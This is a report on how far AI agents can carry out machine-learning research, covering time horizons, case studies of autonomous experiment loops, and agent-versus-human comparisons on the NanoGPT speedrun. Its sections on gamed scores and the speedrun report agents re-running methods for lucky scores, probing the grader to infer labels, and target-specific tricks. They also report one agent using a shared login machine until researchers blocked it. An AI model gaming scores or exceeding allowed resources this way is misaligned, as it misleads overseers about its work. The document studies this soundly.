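Here *t* is the time a person needs and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is

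*h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% reliability and under 4 minutes at 95%. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because a few broken tasks could distort them, so the last two figures are rough. They still show how much shorter tasks must be when a model needs to succeed almost every time.

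The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone, but when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

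On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task, and running an agent again helps only on tasks with mixed results. The formula for cost per accepted improvement assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at a single difficult edit often aren't.

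### Horizons in 2026

Horizons grew so fast that METR had too few long tasks to measure them reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

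For research agents, the results on short tasks are more useful than the uncertain results on the longest ones. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of tasks that take a person under four minutes and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Most edits to a small training script take about that long. A model from early 2026 could therefore probably get nearly all of them working, provided the script was described as clearly as METR's tasks.

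The time-horizon scale itself also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

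*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times, which METR's method treats as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope, so METR's data are better evidence of the speed of progress than of the length of task a given model can do.

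METR published a new task set on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold under METR's early 2025 estimate of a doubling every seven months.

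Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. "A working week" is therefore a rough description. A constant error in the estimates would not distort the doubling time, but a tendency to misjudge long tasks more than short ones could.

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound over a job with many steps. If all *n* steps of a job must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *s*, the whole job succeeds with probability *s* to the power *n*. At 95% per step, a 20-step job succeeds only 36% of the time.

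| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles its chance of finishing a 20-step job. This is partly why the length of tasks that models complete can grow quickly while their scores on short tasks barely change.

Agents do better than the table shows when they notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose an agent with 95% success per step spots four out of five errors and gets one more try at each, with the same 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 98.8%, and it completes the 20-step job 79% of the time. If it spotted every error, it would complete the job 95% of the time. Reading and repairing errors can matter as much as getting the code right the first time.

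Mistakes also matter less in the research cycle than in a job where every step has to be right, because the agent can undo a failed edit. A hidden error in an edit it keeps is more serious, since every later experiment builds on that edit. If 1% of accepted edits contain a hidden error, the chance that the code has at least one is 18% after 20 accepted edits and 63% after 100. Re-testing edits before accepting them lowers that chance, but only for errors that affect the test result.

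### Private code, code quality and work without a score

Most coding tests use public code, because anyone can copy it and its history contains ready-made problems and answers. Companies' private codebases may be very large and follow unusual conventions, and models haven't seen them in training. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code licensed from companies, with tasks that included billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. The exact score means little because there were only ten tasks, but it suggests that strong results on public projects don't fully carry over to private ones. A research agent inside an AI company would have to deal with the same kind of private code, unlike one that works on a three-file scaffold such as *autoresearch*.

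Code can pass the tests and still not be good enough to keep. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Quality matters less for an experiment that the agent may throw away after five minutes, but over months of accepted changes, untidy code makes each new edit harder and the agent's work harder for people to check.

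Results are weakest where no program can check the answer. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says they found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR had only a few tasks of this kind, so it's hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

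One likely reason for the gap is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well when a computer can check millions of attempts at coding or mathematics. It's much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that the institute expects of an employee. OpenAI also reports lower success on tasks its staff assign than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to dispute what people infer from time horizons about real research. An agent that tunes a training script avoids much of this difficulty, because a person has already chosen the question and how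 to score the results, and the agent finds out within minutes whether an idea worked.

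## Case reports of agents running small experiments

In 2026 several researchers and companies described agents that ran hundreds of machine-learning experiments with little supervision. The cheapest experiments cost about 30 cents each, including the cost of the agent's own model. Some of the improvements the agents found also worked on larger models. Gains usually came early in a run, and later gains cost much more.

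### One file, one score, five minutes

Karpathy's *autoresearch* lets the agent edit a single training script of about 630 lines. The score is the trained model's prediction error in bits per byte, so lower is better. As an algorithm, it works like this:

1. Train the model for five minutes with the original script and record the score.
2. Edit the script.
3. Train for five minutes with the edited script.
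4. If the score beats the best so far, keep the edit. Otherwise go back to the last version kept.
5. Return to step 2, and continue until someone stops the program.

Computer scientists call this greedy hill climbing, because the search always starts from the best version so far and never accepts a change that makes the score worse. The fixed time limit allows a fair comparison between changes. A larger model, for example, completes fewer training steps in five minutes, so it has to learn more from each one to compete. But the results also depend on the hardware, since a faster GPU completes more steps in the same time.

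Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small language model from nanochat, his own training project. Kahn reports in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and measured how long it took to train to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

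The agent kept only about 3% of its changes, but the experiments were cheap enough to make this worthwhile. If each of the 700 experiments ran for five minutes on one H100, they would cost about $230 in total at the November 2026 median price, or about $11 per change kept. They would take 58 hours on a single GPU, so some runs probably ended early or ran in parallel.

Karpathy later told the agent to look for ideas in another public project on fast training, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. In a comment on Hacker News, he said that this round included new parts for the network as well as better settings.

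Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, which automates the search over settings and network designs. He replied that those older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. The second round supports his point about writing code. But without a conventional search on the same budget, it's hard to tell how much of the 11% required a language model.

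### Sixteen GPUs at once

SkyPilot is a tool for launching jobs on rented computers. Its developers ran a larger version of the experiment, in which they gave Claude Code the *autoresearch* files and 16 GPUs (13 H100s and three H200s). In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which produced valid results. The score improved by 2.9%, from 1.003 to 0.974.

The developers put the computing at under $300 and the agent's model use at about $9, or at most 34 cents per experiment. Their itemized GPU costs total only about $263, which lowers the cost to 30 cents per experiment, or 39 cents per valid result. They assumed an H100 costs about $2 an hour. At the November 2026 median prices, the same run would cost about 58 cents per experiment.

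Using the language model cost only one cent per experiment, partly because the agent planned 10 to 13 experiments at a time. Planning in batches also changed how the agent searched. An agent that changes one setting at a time would reject a higher learning rate if it hurt with the current weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's weights small. It might never return to that rate, even if the rate would help with a lower weight decay. An agent with 16 GPUs can try four learning rates with three values of weight decay and see all 12 results five minutes later. In one such batch, the agent tested six model widths, saw that wider was better, and doubled the width.

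The table shows how quickly the returns fell. The last column assumes 30 cents per experiment.

| Experiments | Main changes | Best score afterwards | Improvement | Cost per 0.001 of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Batch size and other settings | 0.981 | 0.022 | $3 |
| 200–420 | Wider model | 0.977 | 0.004 | $17 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.002 | $21 |
| 560–700 | Optimizer | 0.974 | 0.001 | $42 |
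| 700–910 | Combinations of final settings | 0.974 | under 0.0001 | over $600 |

SkyPilot emphasizes that width mattered more than any single setting, but three quarters of the improvement came in the first 200 experiments, mostly from settings that an ordinary automated search could also have tested.

Some of the later improvement may have come from the hardware. The agent noticed that identical code scored about 0.005 better on an H200 than on an H100, because the H200 completes more training steps in five minutes. It then screened ideas on the H100s and re-ran the best two or three on the H200s. That was a sensible way to use the GPUs, but the 0.005 difference is larger than the agent's total gain after its 420th experiment. If the starting score came from an H100 and the final one from an H200, about a sixth of the total improvement came from the faster processor.

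The developers estimate from a simulation that a single GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same score, about as long as running the same 700 experiments one after another. The parallel search used sixteen GPUs for eight hours, or 128 GPU-hours, so it was nine times faster but used almost 80% more computing. An agent running one experiment at a time could have seen each result before choosing the next experiment, so it might have needed fewer than 700.

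### Longer experiments at Anthropic

Anthropic has tested agents on more expensive research, with the aim of making AI systems safer. In April 2026 it published a study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Their score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

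*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)*

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared their findings on a forum. Each training run took less than two hours. The agents reached 0.97, and their computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. They were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so 0.23 is a low estimate of what people could achieve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also acknowledges that the problem was unusually well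 suited to automation because it has a single objective score.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattering users, in small open-weight models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers also proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

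Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. The $4 covers only the agent's own model. It leaves out the H200 the agent used, which cost $4.61 an hour at the November median. It also leaves out the system that scored each trained model, the monitors that checked the agents' code for cheating, and the human work of choosing and validating the tests. The $22 figure from April included computing, so comparing it with the $4 doesn't show that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

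The total cost also depends on how many hours the work takes. Five agents working for 48 hours would use $960 of model time and, if each kept its GPU throughout, about $1,100 of GPU time. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents tested about 150 methods, while the researcher proposed one and never saw how it scored. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to improve their ideas.

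### How agents search over days and weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a much longer search, which lasted ten weeks. The agent was designing an unusual kind of image-recognition network, and a typical training run took about two and a half hours. It accepted about 35 changes. At the November median price, its 2,400 GPU-hours would cost about $270 per accepted change, compared with the $11 estimated for Karpathy's run.

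The agent's first change added a standard component that the starting design lacked. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by 21 percentage points, about 80% of the total gain on that dataset. Only six of the 29 ideas from the 14th to the 42nd helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of its ideas that changed code instead of settings rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it isn't clear which one helped.

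The agent was also cautious. It never returned to an earlier design to try another direction, and after a bold idea failed, it made only small changes for a while. Near the end, it wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different design, but then proposed another variation on the current one. The study attributes most of this caution to the keep-or-revert rule, which *autoresearch* also uses. An agent that must beat the current best every time has little reason to try a new design that needs several rounds of tuning.

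Several agents working together can also get stuck on similar ideas. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents with the same instructions quickly converged on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point led to faster progress and a better final score. The August results were less clear. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, but starting from the human researchers' ideas brought no improvement. Diverse starting points may matter less when a published method already works.

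### Lucky runs and gamed scores

Training involves some randomness, so the same code gets a slightly different score each time. An agent that keeps every change that scores higher will sometimes keep one that did so by chance. If someone ran identical code 700 times and the scores followed a normal distribution, the best run would on average beat the mean by about three standard deviations. The ten-week agent accepted one change for a gain of 0.01 percentage points, which is a single image in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000. Karpathy's result is more convincing, because he tested all 20 changes together on a larger model.

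Some agents exploited this randomness. In August a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had re-run the same method hoping for a higher score. In April the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On math problems, an agent ignored the weak teacher and picked the most common answer, which was usually right. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They detected and disqualified the entries, but a price per experiment doesn't include the human work this took.

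Agents that don't cheat can still produce a method that works only on the test they used to develop it. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. It closed 2% of the gap on one similar test and made the model worse on another, widening the gap by 12%. Their main experiments used three to five tests for each problem, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

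### From small models to larger ones

In all of these cases, the agent got a numerical score soon after each attempt and could make its changes without understanding a huge codebase. Most of the models were small, which kept experiments cheap. The table gives the approximate computing cost of one attempt at November 2026 median prices, using the H100 price where the type of GPU varied. It includes two week-long runs from August in which Chen and colleagues gave each of 12 agents eight H100s.

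| Case | Model | Computing cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| *autoresearch* | Small language model, trained for five minutes | $0.33 |
| Chen and colleagues, main runs | Language models with 2–7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 30 minutes | $2.30 |
| Ten-week study | Small image models, mostly trained for hours | $63 |
| Chen and colleagues, week-long run | Language model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned | $190 |
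| Chen and colleagues, week-long run | Language model with 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned | $280 |

In the week-long runs, an agent's eight GPUs cost about $31 an hour, nearly eight times the $4 an hour for its own model. Despite the larger budget, the agents working with the 72-billion-parameter model found their best method 80 hours before the end and made 112 more submissions without improving on it.

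Karpathy expects AI companies to let agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger and larger ones. He acknowledges that a frontier company's training code is far bigger than his 630 lines, but calls the remaining work "just engineering". His plan works only if improvements found on small models still help on large ones, and the evidence for that is mixed.

His own 20 changes did carry over to a model twice as deep, and the methods from August worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents used. In the ten-week study, however, three training settings that had helped a small model hurt a larger one with a harder dataset, and the agent didn't recheck them until people told it to. Wen and colleagues also tried one of their agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only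 a method that had originally scored 0.78, so the one that reached 0.97 might have done better.

Agents can avoid the problem by experimenting on the large model directly. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its safety training. In 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%. This is the best evidence here that the approach can work beyond small models. However, the agent could change only the training data, and few people outside an AI company could run the experiment.

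### Which runs people publish

SkyPilot's developers, like Modal, were promoting their own product, a tool for using many GPUs. *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes 198 experiments run without human intervention on a platform that Red Hat sells. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, posted that 37 overnight experiments had improved an internal model by 19%. He probably would not have posted if the agent had found nothing. These reports show that agents can find improvements cheaply, but we can't tell from them how often a run fails.

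Case reports may also understate the human work. The ten-week study is unusually open about this and lists each time people stepped in. Early on, the agent twice tried to train models on the cluster's shared login machine, and the researchers had to block it. They also spent one to two hours a day supervising the agent while it was active. At $50 an hour over 50 working days, that supervision would have cost $2,500 to $5,000, on top of about $9,400 for computing.

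None of these cases compared the agent with a person who had the same amount of computing and number of attempts. The ten-week study did not compare its agent with a human at all, and it describes such a comparison, with a matched researcher, as the experiment most likely to strengthen or overturn its conclusions.

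## Agents and people compared on fixed optimization problems

When agents and people work on the same problem and are scored the same way, agents usually do better on a small budget, but people overtake them as it grows. In a study that METR published in July 2026, the best agent led until the budget reached about $3,300. Newer models have made much more progress on similar problems, though they still rely mostly on techniques that people invented.

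METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early comparison of agents and people on machine-learning tasks with a continuous score. The agents did better on short time budgets, but people kept improving after the agents had slowed down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this to the race between the hare and the tortoise. RE-Bench tracked spending as well as time, but left out the cost of computing for experiments.

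### The expenditure horizon

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones. Because the budget can cover model use, experiment compute and human labor, the expenditure horizon suits a research agent better than a measure based on time alone.

Measuring the size of the improvement also gives more information than METR's time horizon, which counts each attempt as a success or a failure. METR therefore needs fewer runs to tell two models apart.

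Calculating the horizon requires one curve for the improvement the agent makes at each level of spending and another for what people achieve with the same money. METR can measure the agent's curve by running the agent, but the human curve has to come from people's past work. METR therefore needed a problem that people had worked on for a long time, with steady progress and cheap tests.

It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its prediction error on unseen text falls to 3.28. They can change the network, the training method and the code that runs on the GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. At the November 2026 median price, one 85-second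 run costs about 75 cents, not counting start-up time.

The speedrun's models are tiny, but some of its results have been useful for much larger ones. Cunningham and Shetty give the example of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that came out of the contest in October 2024. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and developers have since used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

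### What a 1% speedup costs in human labor

METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on labor for each 1% they take off the training time. It first interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours to save a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. For one record, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and the one that worked was a new way of pairing up parts of the network.

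METR then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind the records and estimate the hours. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but its total for the six records from the interviews was 37% too low. Finished code shows little of the work that went into it. In one case the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments, while the model estimated about seven from the small change that resulted. To correct for this, METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded up.

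The cost of a 1% speedup has been steady since early 2025, even as the training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half. Before that, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, because contributors could borrow known techniques. An original idea took roughly eight times as many hours per 1% speedup as a borrowed one.

METR left out the contributors' own computing costs, which were low. One of them spent about $3,000 on 18 records, or about $170 each. By comparison, the six records took an average of 24 hours of labor each, which would cost $3,600. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

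Human progress probably costs more than the estimated $2,500 per 1%. The contributor with 18 records also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, which METR didn't count. That adds 28 hours per record, enough to double the estimate if other contributors did the same. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers the contributors drew on.

### Five days and $10,000

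METR tested six models, starting each from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once and spend up to $10,000 on GPUs and model use over five days. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few training runs and confirm the promising ones with eight. If an agent declared itself finished too soon, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

Agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the test, so METR put the timer and the scoring code in files the agents couldn't edit, and made sure that the model was untrained when the clock started. Afterwards it re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

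All of the apparent progress by two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, was noise. The other four had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. The table gives the results for the best two. Its last row multiplies the speedup by the share that the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted into the shared code.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-testing | about 1.5% | about 1% |
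| Expenditure horizon | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Share of speedup the maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Acceptable speedup | about 0.9% | about 0.5% |

At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have bought a speedup of about 4%. The agents were ahead for the first few thousand dollars of spending but well behind by the end.

The maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to merge, but some of the larger gains came from ideas that weren't. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the score reached the target. Another froze part of the network when the score was within about 0.001 of the target. These tricks depend on the exact target and would help little in training other models. METR regards them as a form of reward hacking.

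The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds training data to the model, which gave an improvement of about 0.4%. The agent found it by checking how long each training step took. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by shortening the training schedule and giving a larger share of it to the last stage, in which the model reads longer passages. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. But large improvements have also become harder for people to find, so the state of the contest may partly explain why the agents mostly adjusted settings.

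Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR says its scaffold was probably inefficient, because agents with constant access to 32 GPUs ran many experiments they didn't need. A better scaffold would make the same gains cheaper, but METR doesn't expect it to change the horizon much. If an agent gets stuck after a gain of 1.3%, a person matches that gain at about $3,300, whether the agent spent $3,000 or $300 to reach it.

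The estimate of human cost makes a much bigger difference, as METR found when it tried two alternatives.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost for people to gain 1% from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times longer. At $1,000, people overtake the agent before it has found anything substantial, whereas at $2,500 the agent makes its main improvements first. The horizon in dollars is therefore very uncertain, and at $1,000 even the order of the two models changes. The speedup doesn't depend on this assumption and is small in every case.

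METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on the speedrun. By April 2026, people had put roughly 1,650 hours of work into it, worth about $250,000, so a horizon of $3,300 is just over 1% of that.

Some features of the test could have made the agents look worse or better than they are. The starting record already included at least one improvement written by an AI, so some of the easy gains were gone. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. METR discarded an earlier set of runs, which started from a November 2024 record, because the models recalled later records. In one of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". In the runs METR used, no model showed knowledge of records after the starting point.

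### Why twice the budget doesn't bring twice the gain

Running an agent a second time usually doesn't double its gain, even if it beat a person on a budget of $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this by comparing research to picking apples, where each apple is a possible improvement. An agent picks quickly but can reach only the low apples, while a person picks more slowly but can reach the whole tree.

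In the speedrun, Muon was a hard improvement to find because it took original research. Agents' contributions to the public contest have mostly been easier ones. One replaced slow Python loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two GPU operations to avoid storing the intermediate result and saved about 0.9%.

Let *L* be the share of apples within the agent's reach. The agent finds them at rate *a* per dollar and the person at rate *b*. After spending *x* on the agent and *y* on the person, the share of apples still on the tree is

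*share left = L × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − L) × e^(−by)*

The first term covers the easier improvements, which both the agent and the person can find. The second covers the harder ones, which only the person can find, so it stays the same however much money is spent on the agent.

The next table uses invented numbers. The agent can reach 20% of the apples and searches 20 times as fast as the person for the same money (*a* is 2 and *b* is 0.1 per $1,000). Each figure is the share of all apples that has been picked.

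| Budget | Agent alone | Person alone | Agent first, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17% | 10% | 18% |
| $2,000 | 20% | 18% | 25% |
| $3,000 | 20% | 26% | 33% |

The agent finds 17% of the apples with its first $1,000 and only about 2% more with its second, because few low-hanging apples remain. The expenditure horizon in this example is about $2,200.

It makes sense to stop the agent well before that point. Once the low apples become scarce, the next dollar finds more when a person spends it. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on the agent reaches

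*x = ln[L(a − b) ÷ ((1 − L)b)] ÷ a*

which is about $780 here. The last column of the table follows this rule, and at $3,000 it gives a better result than the agent or the person alone. The expenditure horizon therefore tells a company where an agent stops being better than a person, but overstates how much the company should spend on the agent before switching.

The model also implies that agents speed up research in jumps. A new agent quickly finds improvements that the previous one couldn't, and then progress returns to the human rate. Running two copies of one agent is less useful than hiring two people, since the copies compete for the same easy improvements. In the spring of 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated very loosely that an agent could advance a well-optimized algorithm as much as a professional would in a week to a month.

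They describe the model as a simplification. It leaves out the help that agents give people and assumes that a human discovery doesn't create new easy improvements. In practice, a new network design brings new settings, which agents are good at tuning. The model also assumes that progress depends only on search effort, although scarce computing can limit research too.

METR's runs fit the model only roughly. The older models did stop improving at a low cost, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining about the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Raising their budget from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore helped only about as much as raising it from $500 to $1,000.

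### What newer models changed

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models, several of them newer than those in METR's study. The company used a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. An agent has to find changes that make the model learn more from each step, because making the code run faster doesn't reduce the number of steps.

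The agents started with a recipe that took 3,290 steps and the information that a better one existed. The best human entry reportedly took 2,600 steps. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access, and the longest run lasted more than eight days. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. The table gives the share of the 690-step gap that some of the models closed.

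| Model | After 24 hours | At the end of the best run | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 at that point could therefore be luck, but its lead over Opus 4.8 was three times the typical difference. Fable 5 then doubled its result over the next week. Keeping eight H200s for 8.7 days would cost about $7,700 at the November median, so the run was in the same price range as METR's.

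Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced. Stronger models repeated a borderline experiment three times and did the full eight runs only when the result looked promising. They also retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried combining changes that had each made the score worse and found some pairs that helped.

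The agents in the best runs were also more careful about noise. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of how much scores vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs tended to finish near the top. In 42, it also found that repeating an experiment with the same random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices, still gave a slightly different score. This remaining variation is much smaller, so an agent that compares two recipes on the same seed can detect smaller improvements for the same money.

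These results look much better than METR's partly because the agents had an easier starting point. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's test and the training time by about 1.5% in METR's. METR started from a recent record, after people had found most of the easy improvements. Prime Intellect started from an older recipe and let the agents find many of those improvements again. It didn't estimate what the same progress would cost in human labor, so its results don't give an expenditure horizon for Fable 5.

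None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. This surprised Prime Intellect, since the models seemed to understand the training process well, and it couldn't tell whether the cause was the contest or the models. Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology in which agents given one server with eight H100s for about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

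Another group of researchers tested whether Fable 5 could beat the record in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible using one A100. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

Only Fable 5 beat the record, reaching 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. Most of the gain came from starting with images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then moving to 28 by 28 and finally to the full 32 by 32. Small images require slightly longer training, but they make the early steps so much faster that the total time falls. This technique is common in contests with larger images, but no one had used it in the public CIFAR speedrun. Four of Fable's five attempts included it.

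Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made progress only when the researchers gave them an older solution, and then mostly by shortening its training schedule. Both had thought of changing the image size, but neither tried it. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed the idea, then wrongly recalled that existing solutions already used it. Fable did better here because it tried a known idea in a new place, which goes further than adjusting a schedule but falls short of inventing something like Muon.

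Experiments cost almost nothing in this contest. Two seconds on an A100 cost about a tenth of a cent, while 100 million tokens at an illustrative $5 per million cost $500. In METR's problem, by contrast, experiments took most of the money, although both problems consist of making a small training script faster.

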